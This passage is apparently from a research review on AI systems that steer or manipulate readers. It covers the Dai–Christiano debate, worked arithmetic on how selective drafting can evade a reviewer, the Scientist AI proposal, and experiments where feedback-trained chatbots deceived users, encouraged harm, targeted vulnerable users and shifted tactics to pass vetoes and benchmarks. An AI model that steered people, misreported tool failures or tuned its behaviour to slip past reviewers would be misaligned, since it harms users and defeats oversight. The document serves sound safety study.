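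Dai's attack could also rest on a philosophical error that neither Christiano nor Christiano's AI can detect. Christiano responded with a simplified case in which an AI adviser estimates what Christiano would conclude after ideal deliberation, using Christiano's actual opinion as evidence. If the adviser knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker cannot predict which way a message will move the adviser's estimate, because the adviser allows for the message's influence on Christiano.

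The reasoning is sound, but it protects less than it seems to. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty also stays at 30% on average, yet the prosecutor doubles the number of convictions because the judge convicts whenever that belief reaches a threshold. Christiano listed other complications, including that nobody has defined ideal deliberation and that an attacker may know things about other people that the defender does not.

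Christiano then conceded that although a defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages does more to induce a belief, it can't tell whether a message is *surprisingly* effective or whether honest thinking about the subject leads to that belief anyway. This is because the defender doesn't see the drafts the attacker chose from. At first it wouldn't know whether it was seeing chance or manipulation, but Christiano thought that after a few instances it would notice that the errors kept going in the same direction.

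### One note chosen from sixteen

The following arithmetic is an illustration and comes from neither source. Suppose the hospital's system writes 16 ordinary drafts of a note, any of which an honest writer might have sent, and sends the one most likely to make the patient choose surgery. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations more effective than an ordinary draft. The size of that gain depends on how much wording affects the patient's choice. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points in the chance of choosing surgery, sending the best draft adds about 3.5 points.

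Now give the reviewer the perfect ability to rank the note's effect against everything an honest writer might have sent. An honest writer produces a note in the top 1% just 1% of the time. The selecting writer does so about 15% of the time, since any of the 16 drafts might land there. Such a note is therefore about 15 times as likely to come from the selecting writer. For ever narrower slices at the top, this likelihood ratio approaches 16 and never exceeds it. (For a note that beats a fraction *u* of ordinary drafts, the ratio is 16*u*¹⁵.)

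Suppose a reviewer starts with a 1% suspicion that the system selects its notes this way, or odds of 1 to 99. The most incriminating note possible raises the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of just under 14%. A more typical selected note has a stronger effect than 96% of ordinary drafts and raises the probability to about 8%. So even a reviewer who knows the note's effect exactly should still think, after reading one note, that the system is probably honest.

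A reviewer can add up evidence from separate notes by measuring it as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in nats. Each note from a selecting writer provides about 1.8 nats on average (ln 16 − 15/16). Raising suspicion from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 nats, or about three notes, and raising it from 1% to 99% takes about five notes. These counts fit Christiano's "few instances" well.

| Drafts to choose from | Average gain per note (standard deviations) | Highest suspicion after one note | Average evidence per note (nats) | Notes needed, on average, to reach 50% suspicion |
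|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.2 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 4% | 0.6 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 14% | 1.8 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 50% | 3.6 | 2 |

The table also suggests how a steering system could evade the reviewer. Choosing the better of two drafts gains a third as much per note as choosing the best of 16, but the system can do it eight times as often before suspicion reaches 50%. Selecting only occasionally works even better. If the system sends the best of 16 for a random one in ten notes and an ordinary draft for the rest, the evidence falls to about 0.03 nats per note, and the reviewer needs more than 150 notes to reach 50%. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that a steering system would select every note does even worse, because a single middling note would cut their odds of steering by a factor of about 2,000.

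This assumes that the reviewer ranks effects perfectly, which real reviewers, including LLM judges, don't. If the reviewer's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, the evidence drops to about 0.4 nats per note, and it takes about 12 notes to reach 50%. If the predictions are unrelated to the true effects, the reviewer learns nothing, however many notes it reads.

The reviewer must also know how persuasive an honest note would be, and Christiano conceded that it might not know this. If the reviewer overestimates this by one standard deviation, a typical selected note seems only 0.8 standard deviations above average, the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.4, and the reviewer counts the note as evidence of honesty. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If the patient's scans strongly favour surgery and the reviewer hasn't seen them, an honest note will look as if someone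 picked it for its effect.

Finally, the reviewer has to know which effect to look for. If the system is equally likely to be pursuing any of 100 effects, a note that ranks at the top for one of them multiplies the odds of steering by only about 1.15, because ordinary notes often rank high for some effect. The reviewer can still detect a system that keeps pursuing the same effect, but needs about five notes instead of three. If the system pursues a different effect with each patient, the reviewer may not detect it.

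Unlike a patient, a reviewer can pool notes sent to many patients and learn from them that the system selects its wording. But the reviewer still can't tell whether a particular patient received a selected note or an ordinary one.

### Does equal sophistication mean equal knowledge?

Christiano's argument depends on the defender being able to predict whatever the attacker can. Christiano's work on informed oversight gives a reason to doubt that this is easy. As training adjusts a system's parameters over a huge number of examples, the system picks up regularities that nobody has written down. An evaluator can examine the same data, but Christiano acknowledged that it is far from obvious how to guarantee that the evaluator will extract everything the system learned. If the hospital's system has learned from thousands of patients' decisions, a reviewer of equal general ability that has never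 seen those decisions is at a disadvantage.

Review can also make the remaining steering harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure leaves their mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The same should apply to messages, as in the earlier case of a hospital system that loses reward for pushy notes and learns to write subtler ones. The calculation above omits this effect because it assumes the system chooses among ordinary drafts without regard to the reviewer.

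Christiano is probably right that a good enough predictor of effects can recognise a message with a large effect. But Dai is right that this alone won't distinguish manipulation from honest argument. To do that, the reviewer also has to compare the message with what an honest writer would have said given the same facts.

### Are people easy to manipulate?

Engineered messages don't matter much if wording hardly affects anyone. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 post, gives an evolutionary reason to think people are fairly resistant. Human ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from avoiding manipulation themselves. After long selection for both, there shouldn't be many easy ways for an untrusted party to change how someone acts on important matters through a short interaction.

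The post offers some supporting evidence. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Propaganda's measured effects were mostly about one or two percentage points of vote share, although people were often exposed to it for only minutes a week. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to develop extreme forms of manipulation and had little success.

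The post also gives reasons to doubt its own reassurance. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than campaigns do because they have much more time with each person, and an AI companion or assistant could have as much. It wouldn't need to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if the person trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off. Data would also be easy to get. The post estimates that $100 million would pay people to hold 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system and then report their opinions, though it notes that such reports are a poor guide to lasting changes in belief or behaviour.

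The evolutionary argument seems reasonable when a stranger is trying to change someone's politics. It applies much less to the patient note, because the patient trusts the hospital that sent it and may have no settled view on the question. McNeil and colleagues found that wording shifted choices between cancer treatments, even among physicians. Evolution also prepared people for manipulation by other humans, who could not compare the reactions of a million listeners.

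Small effects can add up. If a system's wording raises the share of patients who choose surgery by 3.5 percentage points, that is 350 extra operations for every 10,000 notes. Small effects are also hard to detect. A reviewer who couldn't predict this one would have to measure it, and a conventional trial would need roughly 3,000 patients for each version of the note to detect it reliably (assuming that about half choose surgery).

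### Showing the reviewer the drafts and the reasoning

The reviewer's main handicap is not seeing the drafts, so one remedy is to show it all of them. An honest writer who chooses among 16 drafts for unrelated reasons will pick the one that most favours surgery one time in 16. If the system picks it every time, each note multiplies the odds of steering by 16, and two notes raise the reviewer's estimated probability of steering from 1% to 72%. This is only a moderate improvement on what a perfect reviewer could learn without the drafts. The larger benefit is that the reviewer no longer has to guess how persuasive an honest note would be. It only has to rank the 16 drafts by how strongly they favour surgery, and if the scans favour surgery, all 16 will reflect that.

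The reviewer could also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, or use tools that interpret the model's internal activity. Arbital describes this general approach as letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its action, and notes that the overseer must then understand something of how the agent's mind works. If the model wrote that one version will get more bookings, the reviewer has direct evidence of an intended effect. If the reasoning never mentions bookings, that is much weaker evidence that the effect was unintended, because the model may not have written down everything that influenced its choice.

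There may often be no drafts or relevant reasoning to find. If the selection happened during training, the finished system may write survival-first notes directly, without considering alternatives or thinking about bookings. The evidence of an intended effect is then in the training history, so a reviewer would need to know what the reward was and how the system's notes changed during training.

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a model's outputs to reflect what it internally believes, and in 2026 researchers still had no full solution. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design in which a model must state the hypotheses behind its predictions in ordinary language, and training penalises it if the probabilities it assigns to them are inconsistent. They think this would expose any knowledge that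 the model can put into words. They acknowledge that it could miss beliefs held in a form the model can't express, and that something inside the model might in principle produce coherent explanations while steering its safety-critical answers. Such tools can therefore give a reviewer good grounds for suspicion, but they can't yet show that a system is hiding nothing.

### Training a model that gains nothing from its effects

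Bengio and colleagues mainly propose removing an AI's motive to shape its messages for their effects on readers. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor that takes a question and returns a probability. They want to train the Predictor so that the effects of its answers never influence what it learns.

The training data is a fixed collection of records, each marked either as an observation or as something somebody said. "A surgeon wrote that this operation is safe" is recorded as a fact about the surgeon, and the Predictor must assign a probability to the separate hypothesis that the operation is safe. This is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without picking up the writers' aims. Training moves the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes's rule would give, based on a broad prior and the records.

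Nothing that happens after deployment can feed back into that training run. Developers can't reward the Predictor for good outcomes or choose between two versions by how well each did in use. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. Later observations may go into the dataset for a future Predictor, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor can forecast that a survival-first note will lead more patients to choose surgery, but causing them to do so doesn't improve its score.

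They make the idea precise by imagining a swap between possible futures that share a past and were equally likely beforehand. Training is consequence-invariant if such a swap doesn't change how it proceeds. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecasts affect which way it goes. The futures above zero mirror those below it. A Predictor that respects this symmetry can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on the symmetries available, and a patient's choice between surgery and tablets may offer few, since the two lead to quite different futures.

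Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error before training, and the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. They argue that both should be small. They suggest that intention can be detected statistically, because it reliably brings about outcomes that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A Predictor that has not been rewarded for such an outcome is very unlikely to reach it.

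Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only for illustration.

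The argument is much weaker for the kind of steering in the patient note. Tipping one patient towards surgery takes only one slanted note, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly set aside harms that a single mistaken prediction could cause. Choosing the best of 16 drafts also lacks the signature they describe, because a writer with no such aim would send an equally effective note fairly often. Even steering thousands of patients might not take thousands of separate errors, because every note comes from the same weights and a single habit of putting survival first would be enough.

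The design also leaves open who writes the note. The Predictor supplies probabilities, and a separate layer of software decides what to release. That layer may consider consequences, but only through explicit criteria that people can audit. It can use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it, and block the answer if the increase is too large. This would give a reviewer a prediction of the answer's effects, which the text alone doesn't provide. Someone would still have to decide which effects count as harms, and a patient choosing surgery plainly isn't one.

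Sometimes choosing which answer to release also means choosing what will happen. Suppose a patient asks how likely they are to choose surgery. If hearing "80%" would make it 80%, and hearing "30%" would make it 30%, both forecasts are accurate, and there is no way to choose between them on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the outer layer too, which might prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. This would steer the patient, but a reviewer could at least read the rule used to choose the forecast.

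All of this is still theory. The paper reports no experiments and gives requirements, but no finished method, for sorting the training data. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour, so a reviewer would have to inspect or trust the training process. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a wider system that also needs partly independent checks.

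Even if the training worked perfectly, it would remove only the effects that the system intends. A system that copied survival-first wording out of habit would still make patients more likely to choose surgery.

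## Models rewarded for how readers respond: training experiments

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would gain nothing from its effects on people. Other researchers have rewarded language models for how readers respond, to see whether the models start steering people without being asked to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, describes the most detailed of these experiments. The researchers trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from the people they talk to. Companies have good commercial reasons to do the same, since users' ratings cost nothing to collect and people use a chatbot more when they like it.

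### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four settings. In therapy-talk, a user with a problem such as drinking or gambling writes to a therapy chatbot. In booking-assistance, a user wants to book a flight or a table, but the chatbot's booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error. In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In political-questions, a user asks about a contested subject in a way that reveals their own views.

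All the users were simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 conversation openings, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. In action-advice, GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings instead and also judged how likely the user was to go ahead. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

Training started from a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that already had safety training. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to adjust the model towards the former and away from the latter. They repeated the process with the new model.

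Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-talk, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The model called this a temporary loan and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. When a booking failed in booking-assistance, the model claimed it had succeeded, carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the user should make the trip. In political-questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views. In action-advice, it left out the drawbacks of what the user was considering, and many more users went ahead. Gemma-2 models, including the largest (27 billion parameters), developed the same problems.

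No one instructed the chatbots to behave this way. The therapy chatbot's instructions described its role as helping its patient. The booking result is slightly less clear-cut, because the instructions noted that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it. The error message template also ended by telling the chatbot not to suggest a booking after an error. That may have made it easier for the chatbot to learn to talk users out of booking, but it doesn't explain why the habit grew as training went on.

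### Singling out the vulnerable 2%

Most people who ask a therapist about their drinking probably don't want encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues ran therapy-talk again with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the harmful behaviour, and the rest gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

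Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect on gameable users was about as strong as when they were far more common. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn to discuss Paris without 5% of its training text being about the city. If so, a service with many millions of users could supply enough examples even if gameable users were very rare.

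The word "gullible" might have made it too obvious which users were gameable, so the researchers also tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colours faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because a note that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

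The behaviour in the colour experiment would be hard for reviewers to catch. A reviewer might check whether advice changes when a user seems vulnerable, but would have no reason to check whether it changes with the user's favourite colour.

### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions and measures how much a hint about the user's answer changes the model's accuracy. Another measures whether a model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each.

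The scores barely moved for most of the models. The therapy-talk and political-questions models scored a little higher than the original model when every user was gameable, but the therapy-talk model scored the same as the original when only 2% of its users were gameable. The action-advice model even became less sycophantic on the tests as its advice got worse.

The obvious explanation is that no user in the tests looks gameable, so the tests never trigger the behaviour. A commenter on the forum post asked whether the tests would work if the prompts included the notes on a vulnerable user. The researchers expected this to raise the scores a lot, and thought that running tests with each user's stored notes would be affordable but would still miss some of the harm. The tester would also need those notes, which an outside reviewer usually doesn't have.

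The researchers also tried mixing conventional safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk. It did improve the test scores, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was getting better.

### Letting a second model veto bad conversations

The more promising remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried a short prompt asking whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using some of the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often reduced the harm, but none worked consistently across the four settings.

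In therapy-talk and political-questions, the veto model was good at recognising harmful conversations. The chatbot learned the behaviour anyway, and by the end of training the veto model was rejecting almost all of its therapy conversations. According to the researchers, slightly encouraging replies passed the veto and earned better ratings than neutral ones, so the chatbot learned to be more and more encouraging, even past the point where the veto applied. The veto model would have blocked most of these replies if it had screened them before users saw them. A reviewer can therefore be good enough to screen a model's messages but not to filter its training data.

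In booking-assistance and action-advice, the veto model often failed to detect the problem. This happened in booking-assistance even though the model could see the failed tool calls, and its prompt explained that users could not see them and that hiding an error was an example of deception. Training with the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot replies that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first. This user might never suspect anything, whereas a user who had been told that a booking succeeded would eventually find out that it hadn't.

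Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the reward for manipulation remains after each form is removed. The experiment shows one form replacing another, but not how many more a better reviewer would face.

### What the models wrote as their reasons

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, which the models had not done in training. One therapy-talk model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. In a deliberately extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually stating that the doctors were wrong.

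The booking-assistance models are more relevant to a reviewer who hopes to find the motive in the reasoning. In the published example, a user wants to fly to Bali but is nervous about the monkeys there, and the flight search fails. The model trained without a veto wrote that it should give a helpful answer without mentioning the error. The model trained with the veto wrote that it should reassure the user by suggesting other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and its reasoning didn't mention the error. In this one example, the model with the subtler behaviour also wrote the more innocent-looking reasons.

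### Audiences that choose between two messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded persuasion more directly. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personas, who each said what they thought of the messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that the majority chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people said.

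A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems such as claims the source didn't support. In one example, the product description for a watch case never mentioned its material, but the trained model's pitch said it was soft silicone. The results for text feedback were as follows.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
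|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

(Misleading means misrepresentation for sales and disinformation for the other tasks.)

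El and Zou conclude that competition for an audience erodes alignment, even when the model is told to stay truthful. The effects are fairly consistent in direction, but the percentages in the abstract make them sound larger than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, while Llama's posts became more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

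After training, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons, almost 6 points more than an even split. The checker flagged only 2.6% of them as misrepresentation. Even if those had won every comparison, they would have added only 1.3 points, so most of the gain must have come from pitches the checker passed. Those pitches may have been clearer or better written, or they may have misled people in ways the checker wasn't looking for. The win rate and the checker's verdicts don't show which.

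El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The test fills part of the gap left by Dütting and colleagues, who never showed people the slogans that won their search. But nobody spent any money, and the test covered only one model and one task.

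### Asking again after the outcome

A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the chatbot's incentive to inflate the prediction by collecting the rating later. In its method, called hindsight simulation, a simulated customer makes a decision after each conversation, a model simulates what happens next, and the customer then rates the chatbot. The chatbot gains little by overselling a product if the customer learns what it is really like before giving the rating.

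In their main setting, a customer shops for a product such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision from the customer's point of view. Buying nothing scores 0, buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying one with it scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score.

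Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so customer satisfaction scores would not have revealed the difference between the two chatbots. This is also some of the best evidence here that the problem isn't limited to simulated users, because real people made worse choices as a result of training on simulated feedback. They didn't have to be especially vulnerable for this to happen, since none of them could see the products' features.

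A reviewer with the list of features would have caught the false claims at once, so this experiment shows only that customers can miss them. Hindsight ratings would also help less with the patient note, because a patient who has surgery learns how it went but never how the tablets would have gone. In the hospital example, about 90% of operations turn out well, compared with 70% of courses of tablets. Hindsight ratings might therefore reward a note that makes patients more likely to choose surgery, including patients who would have refused it if the note had described the risk as a 10% chance of death.

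### Do larger models resist?

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings used by Williams and colleagues. Half the users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, and recorded the largest gap during training.

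In therapy-talk, larger models tended to exploit gameable users less. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less than every smaller one. Larger models tended to exploit these users more in action-advice (+0.81) and political-questions (+0.72).

To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step to resemble therapy-talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. But the result came close to that of therapy-talk only when the researchers also described users' vulnerability openly and made the two kinds of user write alike. In the original action-advice setting, the only clue that a user was gameable was that they sounded as if they wanted validation. Larger models seem more careful when told that someone is vulnerable, but also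 better at noticing and exploiting a hint in someone's tone.

In therapy-talk, size alone did not prevent exploitation. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The researchers also could not reliably predict which models would become exploitative. Three of the Qwen models started with no gap and ended up far apart. Of seven standard safety tests, only one for sycophancy strongly predicted exploitation, and only in action-advice.

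Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that compares five replies to the same message, so it can only reinforce replies the model already writes fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the highest-rated sixteenth of a large pool of different conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of being reinforced. This difference may explain why some of the models in Eshuijs and colleagues' later study were more resistant to learning harmful behavior.

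All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy (2026) give a reason for concern in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They tested reasoning models on tasks including sales and customer service, and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases specification gaming, meaning behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designers wanted. Steering readers for a reward is one form of specification gaming.

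### The trouble with simulated users

The most serious objection to the experiment by Williams and colleagues is that they wrote the vulnerability into it. In one version of therapy-talk, they told the rating model in its prompt that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend, so it's not very surprising that a chatbot trained on those ratings does so. The simulated users are also more consistent than real people, who often leave no rating or change their minds.

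Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as the booking tool that never works and the harmful choices that always turn out well. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Since 2% of users was enough, the result matters as long as a few real users reward bad advice. They think some will, because people like having their views confirmed, notice immediate benefits before later harms, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may even reward harmful replies on purpose. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

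This is a good reply to the claim that the result is meaningless, because some users probably do give a thumbs-up to bad advice they wanted to hear. But the reply doesn't show that real ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from, or that real users who reward bad advice have enough in common for a model to recognise them.

Better simulators could help answer this. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write replies that a judge can't distinguish from those of a particular real user, given that user's history. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator trained on large logs of how people engaged with content. Its predictions improved as the history provided for each user grew from 10 entries to 150. A simulator like this could pick up real weaknesses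 that no researcher wrote into a prompt. It could also give a developer who cares only about engagement a more accurate training target. Neither kind of simulator directly measures whether a message left someone with a false belief or a decision they would regret.

### Pleasing a rater and getting past a reviewer

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which belongs to a different line of work from these experiments, separates studies that give a model a hidden objective from studies in which a model learns to target people through feedback. But a model that learns from feedback may only be learning to please whoever gives the feedback. In therapy-talk, the person who receives the message also rates it, and often already wants to do the harmful thing, so the model can get a high rating by agreeing, without changing anyone's mind.

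Action-advice comes closer to steering. The user is undecided, and the model does better if the user goes ahead, so it has an incentive to influence the decision. But the reward still comes from the user's ratings. The hospital's system in the earlier example gains from bookings instead, while a separate reviewer checks its notes, so it has to affect one reader while satisfying the reviewer.

Of these experiments, booking-assistance with the veto comes closest to that arrangement. The user supplied the reward, GPT-4o-mini acted as the reviewer, and training replaced a lie that the reviewer caught with a nudge that it let through, as we would expect if training selects for whatever earns a reward and passes review. However, the reviewer was a fairly weak model, and the nudge wasn't invisible. The conversation showed the failed booking, and a careful person who saw a warning about subtitles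 after it would probably have become suspicious.

The sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain* have the opposite limitation. Most of the improvement came from text that passed the check, and human readers preferred it too. But the check was run only after training, so training never pushed the model to get past it. None of these experiments rewarded a model for changing real people's decisions while a strong reviewer with access to the facts rejected everything it found misleading.

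## Undisclosed steering and whether people notice it: experiments with human readers

The training experiments relied mostly on simulated readers. To find out how real people respond, researchers have usually just told a model which way to steer them, then recorded what people chose and whether they noticed anything.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did this with online shopping. They recruited 2,012 people who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles to receive after the study.

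### Choosing a free e-book

Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b. Each time the assistant searched the book catalogue, it received the five closest matches, and the software picked one at random to count as "sponsored". On the search page, two of every ten results were sponsored. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they suited people as well as the others on average, and someone choosing without influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

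The search page put sponsored books at the top without disclosing the sponsorship. One version of the assistant similarly showed the sponsored book first, using the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three versions, the assistant wrote the descriptions itself and was instructed to get people to choose sponsored books. In the strong version, it was instructed to push hard and never reveal the sponsorship. In the labelled version, it was also instructed to push hard, but participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those products. In the subtle version, it was instructed to persuade people without raising suspicion.

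| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, strong persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that participants chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with strong persuasion as with search. The comparison with the plain chat is more informative because the interface is the same. Strong persuasion raised the rate by 34 percentage points over the plain chat, so about one participant in three chose a sponsored book because of what the assistant wrote. Subtle persuasion raised it by 14 points, or about one participant in seven.

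Some models may be much better than others at persuading people while hiding it. Under the subtle instructions, 51% of people using Gemini chose a sponsored book, compared with 29% of those using DeepSeek. When DeepSeek just showed the sponsored book first, 26% chose one. The differences between the five models were not statistically significant, but only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed large differences.

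None of the models came up with the idea of promoting these books. The strong and subtle prompts also told them, truthfully, that participants had consented to deception, which may have made the models more willing to comply. The experiment measures what a shop could get these models to do, and provides very little evidence about what they would do without such instructions.

### How the researchers scored detection

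After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of every book the system had shown them and ticked the ones it seemed to favour. Their detection score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero.

Participants averaged only 17.9% under strong persuasion because 78% of them said they had noticed nothing. Among those who did report bias, about 80% of the books they ticked were sponsored, and even in the subtle condition the figure was 68%. Participants therefore weren't worse than chance at spotting promotion, although someone who always answered yes and ticked one book at random would have a higher average score, about 20%.

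About 11% of people in the plain chat also reported bias, although its descriptions were neutral, and they were not very good at saying which books it favoured. The 14.6% who reported bias in the subtle condition was statistically indistinguishable from that 11%. Telling the assistant to be subtle therefore reduced suspicion almost to the background level, while the assistant still changed the choices of one customer in seven.

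Participants in the label condition had read a warning and could see which books were sponsored, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to what the assistant told them. Some participants may also have felt that openly labelled promotion isn't bias, in which case their answer was reasonable and they were wrongly counted as fooled.

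Participants' choices are better evidence that the labels did little, since more than half of the people who saw labels still picked a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 points lower than with strong persuasion and no labels, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the uncertainty ranges from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so labels may have helped somewhat. The researchers also ran the two conditions a few weeks apart, with separately recruited participants.

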